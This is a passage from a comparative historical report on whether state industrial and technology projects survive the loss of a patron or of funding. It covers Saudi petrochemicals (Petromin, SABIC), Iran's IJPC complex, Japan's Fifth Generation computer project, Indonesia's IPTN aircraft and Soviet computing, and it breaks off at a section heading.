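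That March, a nephew killed King Faisal. Oil prices had risen steeply in 1973 and the treasury was fuller than it had ever been, which makes this close to the rare case of a change of ruler with no change in funding. The new king, Khaled, left much of the government to Crown Prince Fahd, who wanted to industrialise much faster than Faisal had.

Fahd had told Western friends in 1973 that Yamani had too much power. In October 1975 he helped to arrange a cabinet reshuffle that created a Ministry of Industry and Electricity under his young protégé, Ghazi al-Gosaibi. Yamani lobbied to keep petrochemicals in Petromin, but a committee under Prince Sultan, Fahd's full brother, gave them to the new ministry and left Petromin with refining and fuel distribution. Petromin had lost its most promising business within about seven months of King Faisal's death.

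Gosaibi's staff then reviewed Petromin's proposals and abandoned or renegotiated every one. They had good technical reasons. Foreign companies had already warned that most of the large ventures would barely be profitable, and Petromin's planners had assumed unlimited gas and given little thought to shipping costs. But Gosaibi also had a political interest in finding fault with the work of Yamani's men. The review closely resembles Beria's in 1953, when a man new to the job also had both honest advice and his own reasons to act on it.

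Petromin's role fairly clearly depended on Faisal, but the petrochemical programme did better without him, because he had done the most to restrain development spending. Another body took over the programme and redesigned the plants. A forecaster in early 1975 could have correctly predicted that Saudi Arabia would become a large petrochemical producer, but would probably have wrongly named Petromin as the company responsible.

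### What Fahd's men built

In 1975 the government set up a Royal Commission to build two industrial cities, at Jubail on the Gulf and Yanbu on the Red Sea. Fahd chaired it, and his vice-chairman was Hisham Nazer, the planning minister and Yamani's former deputy. Neither Yamani nor Taher got a seat. The commission provided ports, utilities and housing. The trade paper OGN later estimated that the state had spent about $20 billion on infrastructure and services in the two cities.

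SABIC followed in 1976 with $2.8 billion of capital, about a seventh of that sum. Gosaibi was its chairman, and Abdulaziz al-Zamil, also from his ministry, was its chief executive. They deliberately organised it differently from Petromin, as a company with a small management, and the state later sold 30 percent of the shares. SABIC took a foreign partner for most of its large plants. Shell, Mobil and a Mitsubishi-led group, which had all negotiated with Petromin before 1975, now built with SABIC instead, each typically owning half of a plant.

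Four things protected the firm, and they did different jobs.

- **Cheap gas.** Crude oil comes out of the ground with gas dissolved in it, and Saudi producers used to burn off much of this gas. The state built a network, the Master Gas System, to collect it and pipe it to Jubail and Yanbu.
- **Export income.** SABIC sold most of its output abroad. No Saudi consumer had reason to petition the king for cheaper polyethylene, and the sales brought in dollars that didn't pass through the budget.
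- **Partners with money at stake.** A foreign company that pays for half of a plant has a strong reason to refuse one that can't make a profit. It also brings technology and customers.
- **Access to the ruler.** The crown prince chaired the body that supplied the land, power and water. An official who obstructed SABIC would have had to obstruct Fahd.

Cheap gas makes SABIC's profits hard to interpret. Suppose a plant buys 100 million units of gas a year at $1 each, while a power station would have paid $3. Then $200 million of the plant's annual profit is a subsidy from the state. If the gas would otherwise have been burned at the wellhead, the subsidy costs the state almost nothing, but that was a more realistic alternative in the 1970s than it is in a country with a large demand for electricity. OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises in the Middle East and North Africa* (2013), which Hertog helped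 to write, makes a similar point about Gulf firms' subsidised inputs and exemptions from regulation, saying that the case for them may have been stronger when the industries were new.

Even so, Saudi Arabia was producing more than 20 million tonnes of petrochemicals a year by the mid-1990s, according to MEED's *Iran fast making up for lost time*. SABIC also took over Petromin's fertiliser venture, which had ended in arbitration, and made it profitable. Hertog concludes from Petromin's record that Saudi Arabia could not have built a company like Aramco from nothing. This seems a little too strong, since Saudis did build SABIC from nothing, although foreign companies supplied much of the technology.

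### The same king's refinery

Petromin kept its refineries, which make a useful comparison because Fahd was now the patron of both businesses. At Rabigh on the Red Sea, Petromin built an export refinery with John Latsis, a Greek shipping magnate who had done business with Taher and who designed large yachts for Fahd. The refinery became the king's pet project. It was technically unsophisticated, and people in the industry thought Latsis was overcharging for it. It began production only in 1990, after long delays. Petromin's output of refined products rose from 226,000 barrels a day in 1970 to just 349,000 in 1984, despite heavy state spending.

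The patron, the country and the oil price were the same for both, so the king's favour can't explain why one business thrived while the other became an embarrassment. How the two bodies worked can explain quite a lot of the difference. Many of Petromin's employees appeared underqualified, and Taher kept control of operations himself. Middlemen took commissions on its oil sales. In 1979 it emerged that the Italian state company ENI had agreed to pay $115 million in commission on one supply contract, part of it for Petromin officials.

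Petromin's leaders nevertheless outlasted their royal patron by more than a decade. Fahd dismissed Yamani in October 1986, after the oil price collapsed, and Yamani learned of it from television. Taher, whose boss was now his old rival Nazer, lost his job in December. In 1988 Nazer moved the refineries into a new company, Samarec, which had more freedom to hire and spend than Petromin ever had and reportedly rented 600 Lexus cars in a single deal.

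Samarec also had to sell fuel at home for hardly more than it cost to produce. Nazer begged King Fahd to raise the price, but Fahd was facing organised political opposition for the first time in his reign, and in 1992 he lowered it. Samarec could not pay Aramco for crude oil, and in 1993 Fahd dissolved it and gave its assets to Aramco.

Samarec is awkward for the simple view that protection is what counts. It had its own staff rules, controlled its own spending and had a chairman close to the king. This independence kept ministries from interfering, but it also let managers waste money. Foreign partners and customers imposed discipline on SABIC, whereas Samarec served motorists, whom the king could please at the company's expense.

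Aramco, by contrast, kept its American-style management after the state had bought all of it by 1980. Its Saudi managers, many of whom it had trained in the United States, were the most determined opponents of a merger with Petromin, and would probably have caused a political crisis if the king had forced one. Staff like these can keep protecting an organisation after its founder has gone, which his favour can't. Petromin remained as a legal shell until the government wound it up in October 2005, two months after Fahd's death.

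### Iran's complex at Bandar Khomeini

Enayat (1994), in *Japan, Iran, and the Oil Business*, tells the history of Iran's largest petrochemical project, which went through a revolution and a war. Mitsui and Iran's National Petrochemical Company began talks in 1968 and formed the Iran–Japan Petrochemical Company in 1973, with each side owning half. Mitsui wanted a secure supply of oil for Japan, while the Shah's government wanted industry and technology.

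The revolution stopped construction in March 1979, when the complex was 85 percent complete. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran resumes construction on petrochemical complex* (1980) and MEES's *IJPC Future in Doubt* (1989) both give that figure, but they may well share a source, so their agreement doesn't prove much. The date of the restart is less certain. The Iranian oil ministry announced that work had resumed in March 1980, but in May a Mitsui spokesman said it would resume by the end of that month, according to The Christian Science Monitor. According to Enayat, the Japanese had only just arrived to restart construction when Iraq invaded on 22 September. Very little can have been built between the revolution and the war.

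Iraqi aircraft first bombed the site, about 100 kilometres from the border, on 24 September. The Japanese staff fled to Tehran, and on 14 October their consortium formally withdrew them until a ceasefire. Refugees from the ruined cities nearby moved into the company's camps and stayed for the rest of the war.

Iran's new rulers kept the Shah's project, although successors are usually expected to drop such projects. The prime minister, Mohammad Ali Rajai, called it a "monument to the revolution", and Iranians knew it as the Imam's project, after Ayatollah Khomeini. In December 1981 the energy minister argued for pulling out because costs had soared, but the head of the petrochemical company dismissed this as one man's opinion. A month later Iran offered the venture a $540 million loan to repair the damage and finish the work.

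Mitsui wanted to leave the project as early as November 1980 and hoped to claim on its government insurance. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), in effect Mitsui's own patron, said the company could claim only if Iran quit or the Japanese banks withdrew. MITI thought a withdrawal by Mitsui would do too much diplomatic damage, since Iran might turn to the Soviet Union for help. Officials who had backed the project from the beginning also seemed to have a personal stake in it.

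Japanese lenders had put $1.36 billion into the project. In Saudi Arabia a partner could turn down a bad plant before paying for it, but in Iran the partner had already paid, so the money it had at stake gave it no way to discipline anyone and several reasons it couldn't leave. In March 1982 Mitsui announced a dividend cut, its first since a merger in 1959, and the next month it asked its employees to take a 2 percent pay cut.

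The partnership formally ended in February 1990, when the Japanese side paid 130 billion yen (about $900 million), according to MEES's *IJPC Partnership Formally Ended* (1990). Iran finished the complex without its Japanese partners. MEED dates the first phase to 1990 and the second, which added about 2.3 million tonnes a year, to August 1994. The last phase was due in 1996 and would bring the total to 3.8 million tonnes. By then the project would have taken more than 20 years and $5 billion, against the $3.2 billion that Mitsui expected in 1980. The remaining 15 percent of the work was expensive mostly because of the war.

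Enayat blames the venture's failure on the partners' conflicting aims and management styles. That may explain why they parted in 1990 instead of rebuilding together after the 1988 ceasefire, but not why the plants stood unfinished for the eight years before the ceasefire, when Iraq kept bombing them.

A comparison with SABIC makes Saudi organisation look better than it should, because Saudi Arabia had no revolution in those years and Jubail did not face years of bombing. According to the National Petrochemical Company, Iran's output rose from only 880,000 tonnes in 1988, when the war ended, to about 7 million in 1995, roughly a third of the Saudi total. Iran's project had none of SABIC's protection. During the 1981 talks, Iran's parliament removed one president and bombers killed the next, and the Japanese worried that any agreement would lapse with the officials who had signed it. A government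 that detested the project's founder still finished it. Protection seems to have affected the speed and cost, but perhaps not whether the project was built.

### Whether anyone ever tested SABIC

The obvious objection to using SABIC as evidence is that its patron, Fahd, stayed in power throughout its first two decades. He directed economic policy as crown prince from 1975, became king in 1982 and reigned until 2005, although a stroke in 1995 left most of the work to his half-brother Abdullah. The 1982 succession didn't threaten the firm, since its sponsor became king.

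Supporters of the organisational view can reply that the firm survived a long period that was lean by Saudi standards. Oil income fell sharply after 1982, and budgets stayed tight until the late 1990s, which is closer to fifteen years than the two decades sometimes cited. Hertog notes that the government protected salaries and made almost all of its cuts in capital spending and state contracts, the money that industrial projects depend on. The same shortage destroyed what remained of Petromin's credibility as a refiner.

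This reply is about half right. The lean years severely reduced state funds, but they came under a king who was friendly to SABIC. The firm's first large plants began operating around the mid-1980s, so most of the construction money had already been spent when the oil price collapsed. A finished plant with cheap gas and foreign customers is worth running whoever built it. By then SABIC needed little from the treasury, so a shortage there could do it only limited harm.

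A king who is short of money can still hurt a profitable firm by raising the price of its gas, taking its cash or making it hire graduates whom his ministries can no longer afford. Fahd did something like this to Samarec when he cut fuel prices. He appears to have left SABIC alone, which is evidence that it was protected, though only in the way a sponsor protects his own creation.

The Royal Commission, which spent money rather than earning it, had a harder time. According to OGN, the commission set up a $666 million utility company with SABIC, Aramco and the Public Investment Fund, the sovereign wealth fund, to reduce its dependence on government support.

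The later successions tested SABIC less than they appear to. Abdullah came closest to being an outsider, since he was Fahd's half-brother rather than a full brother. But SABIC was almost twenty years old when he took over the daily work of government, and he had no evident quarrel with the company. Oil prices were rising again by the time he became king in 2005.

Salman, Fahd's full brother, succeeded Abdullah in January 2015, after oil prices had fallen sharply. From 2016 his government raised gas and electricity prices for industry and households, and Hertog finds that petrochemical exports stagnated after 2014. This was the closest SABIC has come to facing a new ruler and a shortage of money at the same time.

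In June 2020 Aramco bought 70 percent of SABIC for $69.1 billion from the Public Investment Fund, which also pays for NEOM (SABIC, 2020). That price values the whole firm at almost $99 billion, but it is a poor measure of SABIC's worth because the state controlled both the buyer and the seller. According to McQue (2020), SABIC had lost value since the two sides first agreed the deal, and the final terms dropped the up-front cash payment and extended the instalments to 2028.

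SABIC still employs its own engineers, and shareholders other than Aramco own 30 percent of it, so it counts as continued rather than absorbed. Its strategy is less clearly independent, since Aramco bought the majority stake to speed up its own expansion into chemicals.

SABIC's recent results are weak for a national champion. It lost 4.84 billion riyals (about $1.3 billion) in the first nine months of 2025 and 320 million riyals in the same months of 2026, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24 (2026). It made a profit in the third quarter of 2026, and Jain (2026), in *Sabic returns to profit in third quarter as revenue rises*, reports 14 percent growth in revenue despite the regional conflict. SABIC's ability to keep operating after losing more than a billion dollars in nine months shows that it has some protection, although this now comes more from a rich parent company than from a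 king.

Saudi Arabia has avoided what happened to Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA. Venezuela took over its foreign oil companies by agreement in the 1970s, and their Venezuelan managers successfully lobbied to keep the old structures inside PDVSA. Hertog ranks PDVSA with Aramco among the most efficient national oil companies of its kind. Hugo Chávez, an elected populist president, later stripped it of its autonomy because he wanted its money for his supporters. Its own budget, professional staff and good record did not protect it.

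Venezuela's case fits Hertog's theory well, because the theory requires the absence of rulers like Chávez. It also means that the protection was a feature of the regime more than of the firm. PDVSA outlived Chávez and would count as a surviving organisation, even though Venezuela's oil output fell from about three million barrels a day in the late 1990s to well under one million in 2020.

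## The view that money and technology decide: Japan's Fifth Generation project and Indonesia's aircraft

A simpler explanation for SABIC's survival is that cheap gas made its plants worth running under any king. Those who favor this kind of explanation also attribute failures to technology and money, and they think a change of leader at most gives officials an occasion to admit that a project has failed.

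If money and technology decide a project's fate, a project without a personal patron should still end once its technology falls behind, and a project that has run out of money should end even if its main supporter comes to power. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had no personal patron. Indonesia's state aircraft maker lost its government funding in January 1998, and four months later the man who had run it for two decades became president.

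### What the Fifth Generation project tried to build

By the late 1970s Japanese computer makers had largely caught up with their foreign rivals, mostly by learning from them. MITI, the ministry that kept Mitsui in Iran, wanted the next national project to produce something original. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a report for the US Navy's research office in Tokyo, relays two official accounts of the project. According to these, a committee and its subgroups met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981, and in 1982 MITI and private companies set up an institute, ICOT, to carry out the plan. ICOT had a staff of around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

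Engineers numbered the earlier generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense chips. The fifth generation would differ in how it ran programs. An ordinary program lists steps for the machine to carry out in order, while a logic program consists of facts, such as "Ann is Ben's parent", and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". The user asks who Carl's grandparents are, and the machine looks for facts and rules that yield an answer. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. ICOT aimed to build a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and a billion inferences per second.

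The first difficulty was the programming language. ICOT started with Prolog, the best-known logic language. When a Prolog program reaches a dead end, it goes back to its last choice, undoes everything that followed and tries another rule. This is easy with one processor, but when hundreds are working at once, others may already have used the result and would have to undo their work too. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), ICOT's designers therefore dropped this backtracking. In the language that Kazunori Ueda designed in 1985, each rule starts with a test, and once a test succeeds, the machine can't go back and try another rule. This made parallel machines much simpler to build, but they no longer searched through the alternatives automatically, which had been much of Prolog's appeal.

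ICOT eventually built five models of its parallel machine. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists one with 512 processors and another with 256. The museum describes the system as the world's fastest for this kind of work, which means rather little because few other groups were building such machines.

### Six prime ministers and one ministry

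MITI paid for the whole Fifth Generation project but had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance, so the project could have lost its funding in any of its eleven years.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget (billion yen) | Average per year | Prime ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | 8 | 2.7 | Suzuki, Nakasone |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 | 5.5 | Nakasone, Takeshita |
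| Final | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 | 7.0 | Takeshita, Uno, Kaifu, Miyazawa |
| Added year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 | 3.6 | Miyazawa |

Spending on the Fifth Generation project totaled about 54 billion yen, or $417 million at Ishikawa's exchange rate. Six prime ministers held office during the project, including Sosuke Uno, who served for about ten weeks, and trade ministers changed roughly once a year. Annual spending still rose from each planned stage to the next.

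This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all six prime ministers came from the Liberal Democratic Party and the project's patron, MITI, stayed in place throughout. A slightly better test came in August 1993, when the party lost power for the first time since its founding in 1955. A small follow-on project, then in its first year, ran its full two years under three more prime ministers.

The follow-on also explains why sources give different end dates. The original ten-year plan ended in March 1992, and MITI added an eleventh year. The best end date for the project itself is March 1993, which comes from the official account that Kahaner reprints. The IPSJ Computer Museum gives 1992, which is correct if it means the fiscal year, since Japan's fiscal 1992 ended in March 1993. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya 1996) gives March 1995, when the follow-on finished.

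### How ordinary chips caught up

ICOT designed its processors for logic programs. Every item of data carries a tag, a few extra bits that mark it as a number, a symbol or a variable with no value yet. The hardware checks the tag as it works, whereas an ordinary processor needs extra instructions to do so. This design therefore runs logic programs faster than an ordinary chip made with the same technology.

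The advantage lasts only if the special machine reaches users quickly. Suppose it runs logic programs three times as fast as an ordinary chip of the same year but takes three years longer to reach the market. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, they are four times as fast by then, and the special machine is slower than they are when it goes on sale. Makers of ordinary chips can keep up this pace because they spread the cost of each new design over very many customers.

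ICOT's engineers shrank their processor from more than ten circuit boards to one and quadrupled its speed on sequential logic programs every three years. General-purpose microprocessors improved at roughly the same rate, so ICOT was at best keeping up with them. On parallel programs, each processor in ICOT's last machines was only about two and a half times as fast as one in the previous generation.

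In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, the Swedish researchers Haridi and Sundström say the industry clearly shifted to general-purpose hardware in 1985, the project's fourth year. They thought ICOT had not been flexible enough to follow, perhaps because of how the project was organised. They wished ICOT had proposed a few additions to ordinary chips, such as support for tags, that any manufacturer could adopt.

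ICOT's larger programs ran only on ICOT's machines, so a company that wanted to use them needed one of these rare computers. Japanese companies refused to turn the machines into products, according to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009).

### What the evaluators wrote

In June 1992 foreign researchers gathered to evaluate the project. One of them was the American computer scientist Evan Tick, who had spent a year at ICOT on a grant. Tick reported in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision and thought its main failure was the lack of commercially competitive hardware. He wrote that ICOT could be criticised for naively trying to leapfrog the ordinary microprocessor. Building the machines had taught Japanese manufacturers something about processor design, but they could presumably have learned it from a more conventional machine.

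Tick thought the project's main benefit was the experience and training its engineers gained. Engineers from rival companies had worked together and with universities, an unusually large share of them had earned doctorates, and several had become professors. Tick wanted Japan to found a permanent computer science institute to continue this collaboration and training without the pressure to deliver advanced products on a deadline.

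In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) called the project a major success and defended MITI's decision to base it on logic, arguing that neural networks were still about seven years away at the time.

The evaluators were not neutral. Shapiro (1992), whose own programming language had influenced ICOT's, wrote that the meeting seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. One logic-programming specialist after another praised the project and urged MITI to extend ICOT's life, though some called the spending on hardware a mistake. Their criticism deserves more weight than their praise because they wanted the ministry to keep paying.

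Nakamura and Shibuya later argued that the critics had used the wrong standard. They wrote that MITI paid for basic research to benefit the international community, and that the project succeeded in that aim, which was never to make Japanese industry more competitive. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* instead attributes the project to a wish to boost Japan's computer industry.

The best evidence is what people wrote before they knew the result. In 1992 Shapiro reread his 1982 report, which gave the ultimate goal as integrated systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade". He had also expected the project to raise Japan's prestige and refute the charge that Japan only exploited foreign ideas. A system for the major applications of the 1990s would surely have been a commercial product, so "never" is too strong. But the scientific aim was there before the result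 was known, so Nakamura and Shibuya did not invent it to excuse a failure.

### A problem for the technology view

MITI's average annual spending on the project doubled in the intermediate stage and then rose again. If overtaken technology ended projects, we would expect MITI to have cut the budget at some point after 1985. The technology largely determined how useful the machines were, but the project ended when it did because its planned term, extended by a year, was over.

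MITI could stop a project early. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes the Japan Software Company, which MITI organised in 1966 so that Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC could write software for one another's incompatible computers. Hitachi and Fujitsu then decided to make their machines compatible with IBM's, which removed much of the need for the company, and MITI ended the subsidies and dissolved it in 1972. But a later MITI project on software tools ran its full five years, from 1976 to 1981, even though programmers were abandoning the way of working it supported. In the Japan Software case, the companies had changed course. ICOT's industrial partners could ignore its machines without leaving the project, so MITI had less reason to stop it.

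MITI seems to have shifted its attention at the end rather than run out of means. It had a new programme, Real-World Computing, and Treleaven noticed that its plan was almost identical to the Fifth Generation's, with neural networks in place of logic. The ministry went on funding the same sort of project with a different technology. The Fifth Generation's follow-on project moved ICOT's software to ordinary computers running Unix, much as the evaluators had asked. Work on ICOT's special hardware therefore ended without any leader losing power.

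### Indonesia stops the money, January 1998

Industri Pesawat Terbang Nusantara (IPTN), Indonesia's state aircraft maker, began work in Bandung in 1976. B. J. Habibie, an engineer trained in Germany, ran it from the start and was also President Suharto's research minister from 1978. IPTN built helicopters under licence and, with a Spanish partner, a small transport aircraft called the CN-235. It designed the N-250 itself. This propeller-driven airliner, with 64 to 68 seats in its production version, first flew in August 1995. Suharto then announced a $2 billion plan for a larger jet, the N-2130.

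The government had put $1.6 billion into IPTN by mid-1996, according to the trade magazine Flight International. IPTN never fully disclosed its accounts. In 1994, the diversion of reforestation money to the N-250 caused controversy. The N-2130 supposedly had private backing, but Suharto chaired the company that raised the money, and state investors and pension schemes bought some of its shares.

The Asian financial crisis reached Indonesia in the summer of 1997, and by early January 1998 the rupiah had lost 70 percent of its value. Suharto's government turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which arranged a $43 billion rescue with other lenders. Under the terms in the Government of Indonesia's *Indonesia—Memorandum of Economic and Financial Policies* (1998), dated 15 January, the government undertook to stop all budget support, off-budget support and credit privileges for IPTN's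 projects immediately. It also cancelled 12 infrastructure projects and ended the privileges of the National Car, a venture in which one of Suharto's sons was involved. Suharto, IPTN's patron, resigned on 21 May, four months after its funding formally ended.

It is harder to establish when state money stopped reaching IPTN in Bandung. Suharto promised that the company would now have "private funding", but Flight International doubted that indirect state help would stop. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office later found that Suharto had told advisers he would wage a "guerrilla war" against the Fund, and that in February groups close to him were subverting several of the promised reforms. But the cut seems to have affected IPTN quickly. Lewis, who covered the region for Flight International, reported early in 1998 that the company had dismissed two thirds of its roughly 100 expatriate staff.

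### The champion becomes president

Habibie became vice-president in March 1998 and succeeded Suharto in May. If a project's fate depended on its patron's power and interest, the N-250 should then have been safe, since no other successor would have cared about it more.

In June, the IMF's *Structural Policy Commitments*, a progress table for the rescue programme, listed both the end of support for IPTN and an increase in food subsidies as done. President Habibie's son Ilham, a vice-president of IPTN, told Lewis that the company was getting no government support and that its loans had stopped. IPTN put off the airliner's certification from March 1999 to late 2000. Habibie was reportedly ready to "pull the plug" on high-technology projects. IPTN then scrapped its plan for a fourth prototype, and work on the third nearly stopped.

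According to Doyle of Flight International, about $900 million went into the N-250 and related engineering facilities between 1990 and 1998, and American and European certification would have cost an estimated $90 million more. Because the $900 million had already been spent, finishing made sense if a certified airliner was worth more than $90 million.

Lewis reported that the company approached Boeing, British Aerospace and Deutsche Bank for investment, and that potential investors said it would have to restructure first. Habibie's successor, Abdurrahman Wahid, discussed aircraft production with China. His government said China was interested in financing it, but Jeziorski found no concrete agreement between the companies. An investor from Hong Kong withdrew after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

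Technology was part of the reason. By early 1998 the large American commuter airlines were choosing small jets from Embraer and Bombardier over propeller aircraft, and after 2001 airlines could lease used Boeing 737s very cheaply. IPTN also had problems that predated the crisis. American and European regulators had not accepted the processes it used to build the first two prototypes, so it needed a third, which it had originally planned to finish in June 1996. $90 million would have paid only for certificates. A buyer would still have had to finance production and persuade airlines that a company in such trouble would supply spare parts for decades.

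The N-2130 is harder to dismiss on technological grounds, because airlines wanted small jets and Embraer later did very well with a similar aircraft. IPTN had completed the preliminary design but found no partner to pay for development, and it put the programme up for sale.

IPTN, renamed Indonesian Aerospace, survived by selling the CN-235, helicopters, parts and maintenance. It cut its workforce from 15,570 in 1998 to 9,500 by about early 2002, and its annual loss from 791 billion rupiah in 1998 to 58 billion in 2000. Asia Times reports that the workforce fell to 3,600 "almost overnight", but Doyle's figures contradict this. Someone who studies organisations could count IPTN's survival as a success, but the N-250 was short of funds from 1998. By early 2002 the chief executive had told Doyle that the company had decided it could not continue the programme, which amounts to cancellation.

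Habibie's case suggests that money matters more than the patron, because a president who loved the aircraft project couldn't protect it without money. A defender of the patron view could fairly reply that Habibie was never much of a patron, since he was unelected, held office for 17 months, and depended on foreign lenders throughout. But his dependence on lenders mostly supports the view that money decides.

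### Did the money run out, or the will?

An official who wants to end a project can say that the country can't afford it, and outsiders will find this hard to check. A project that seems to have ended for lack of money may therefore have ended because officials no longer wanted it.

Indonesia's accounts give this objection some support. The IMF's evaluators report that subsidies rose from 0.3 percent of GDP in 1996/97 to 4.2 percent in 1998/99, while capital spending fell only from 5.7 to 5.1 percent. GDP shrank by about 13 percent in 1998/99, so the real cut was larger, but the state was still building things. The $90 million for the N-250 was about 0.1 percent of GDP at 10,000 rupiah to the dollar. From June 1998 the lenders were willing to accept a deficit of 10.1 percent of GDP, but the actual deficit was 2.1 percent. The evaluators attribute the gap to a cautious finance ministry, the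 lack of a bond market and limited capacity to spend, so the government had no idle cash. Even so, it could probably have found the $90 million if the lenders had not forbidden it to spend the money on aircraft.

The lenders' condition was partly a political choice. Soesastro, Aswicahyono and Narjoko note that the clove monopoly, the national car and the aircraft industry all involved people very close to Suharto. The World Bank had criticised Indonesia's spending on aerospace about five years earlier, and the evaluators found that reformist ministers had wanted an IMF programme because it gave them leverage. The crisis let Indonesian ministers stop spending that some of them had long disliked, much as Stalin's death let officials carry out a reform he would not have allowed.

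But Habibie himself seems not to have lost interest in the aircraft. Breaking the condition would have risked a $43 billion rescue to save a $90 million programme, during a year of riots and food shortages. Almost any president would have given way, including one who cared a great deal about aircraft. Between 2005 and 2009 his team tried to persuade President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono's government to revive the airliner. In 2012 he founded a private company to build a larger version, the R-80, and he pursued it until his death in 2019.

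Later governments offer better evidence of a loss of will, because they had more money. Asia Times blames the failure of the 2005–2009 effort on lingering IMF austerity, but Indonesia finished repaying the Fund in 2006. President Joko Widodo put the R-80 on a list of national strategic projects without giving it state money, and his government removed it in 2021. The company developing it has since closed. A shortage of money probably explains why the N-250 stopped in 1998, but it can't explain why no government restarted it. By the time there was more money, the market for the airliner had changed and its patron was out of office.

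Lewis found that South Korea and Taiwan were also giving up plans for their own airliners in favour of making parts for foreign ones. Japan, which had no IMF programme, cut its study of a regional airliner to 165 million yen. This suggests causes common to the region, although some of these plans had collapsed before the crisis and none had got as far as the N-250, which was already flying. The crisis also hit Malaysia, but a government investment company there was still negotiating to buy up to half of a British airliner maker, so scarce money did not force every government in the region out of the business.

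A record of Habibie's dealings with the IMF as president would settle his case. The Fund loosened its deficit limit for Indonesia several times in 1998, so its terms were open to negotiation. If Habibie asked for an exemption for the N-250 and the Fund refused, he lost the means to continue. If he never asked, he had other priorities.

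## Did Soviet computing lose a patron or lose to rival ministries?

Foreign lenders stood in the way of Habibie's airliner, but Soviet computer designers more often met resistance from ministries. The ministries made the components, ran the factories and kept the accounts, and only someone above them could overrule them. Khrushchev sometimes did, until he fell from power in October 1964. Soviet computing's setbacks could therefore be explained by the loss of a patron, the ministries' resistance, or a shortage of money and machines.

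### One set of storage tubes

Sergei Lebedev built the first Soviet electronic computer in Kiev, where Mikhail Lavrentiev, a vice-president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, protected the work. Lavrentiev also wrote to Stalin about computers, and a commission under Keldysh warned that the country was neglecting them. In *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), Malinovsky thinks the letter may have prompted the commission. Malinovsky designed computers in Kiev and knew many of the people involved, so his book is detailed but partisan.

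In 1950 Lavrentiev took over an Academy institute in Moscow and brought Lebedev there to build a larger machine, the BESM. The Ministry of Machine Building and Instrument Engineering had its own design, the Strela. Stalin approved both, but only after officials had named the people responsible for each. Lebedev designed the BESM for up to 10,000 operations a second, while the Strela ran at 2,000.

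The BESM's speed depended on its memory. Storage tubes, which work rather like television tubes, hold numbers as charged spots on a screen, and the computer can read any spot immediately. The ministry was the only supplier of these tubes and gave them only to the Strela's designers, so Lebedev had to use metre-long tubes of mercury. These hold numbers as pulses of sound, and the computer has to wait for the right pulse to come round. The wait slowed the BESM to about the Strela's speed. In 1953 the two teams competed for a Stalin Prize, and the ministry's team won.

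Stalin's approval got the BESM into the plan but didn't get it components. Malinovsky doesn't mention anyone asking Stalin to step in, so his intervention might have been enough. Even so, a decade before Khrushchev fell, a ministry could already hold back an Academy designer by controlling a single part.

### Zelenograd and the two Americans

Philip Staros and Josef Berg, who ran a secret electronics laboratory in Leningrad, were Americans whose real names were Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr. They had belonged to the same Communist group and spy ring as Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953. Sarant fled in 1950 after the FBI questioned him, and both men reached the Soviet Union through Czechoslovakia in about 1956. Ustinov, Chelomei's opponent, visited their laboratory in 1959 and gave Staros his own design bureau.

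Staros and Berg wanted the state to build a microelectronics industry. *Whale Jump*, a memoir by Galperin, one of Staros's deputies, reproduces letters the two men wrote to Khrushchev in 1962. Khrushchev visited the bureau on 4 May, and Staros showed him a small control computer called the UM1-NX. People close to Staros joked that the last two letters, N and Kh in Russian, stood for Nikita Khrushchev. Days later, Staros and Berg sent Khrushchev a draft containing almost the whole text of the resolution that the leadership soon adopted. The resolution created a microelectronics centre at Zelenograd, near Moscow, with branches in several other cities. Staros became the centre's deputy scientific director and kept his Leningrad bureau.

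Khrushchev's favour had limits even then. According to Malinovsky, a minister told the designer Burtsev, who chaired the commission testing the UM1-NX, that Khrushchev admired the machine and that the commission had to accept it. Burtsev tested it anyway. It failed, then failed again when some parts burned out, and passed only on the third attempt.

By 1964 Staros was in trouble in both Leningrad and Zelenograd. The Leningrad party leadership resented a foreigner who hired on ability alone and had taken on many Jews and people outside the party. His associates at Zelenograd wanted to run the centre without him. Early that October he and Berg wrote to Khrushchev again, this time to complain about Alexander Shokin, who headed the electronics industry. Khrushchev lost power within days, and his successors passed the letter to Shokin. Shokin then told Staros that "the real creator of Soviet microelectronics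 is the Communist Party". Staros lost his Zelenograd post the next year.

Zelenograd did much better than its founder. Shokin's state committee became the Ministry of the Electronic Industry in 1965, and Zelenograd kept growing under it. In 1966 a plant there began mass-producing a computer memory that Staros's Leningrad team had designed. Among the five outcomes used in this report, Zelenograd counts as a project that continued.

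Even Staros lost his standing slowly. He won a State Prize in 1969, and his bureau designed a combat control system that the navy fitted to its submarines for decades. In 1972 officials merged the bureau into a larger association. Staros had already lost one patron, so his team appealed to the other, Ustinov, by then one of the most powerful men in the country. Ustinov either could not or would not help. The bureau did not regain its independence, and Staros resigned in January 1974.

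If Khrushchev had stayed in power, he would have had to choose between Staros and Shokin. He might have kept Staros in his post for a while, but Shokin ran the whole industry and, by Galperin's account, had arranged the 1962 visit. Zelenograd would have continued either way, because both men wanted it.

### The turn to IBM

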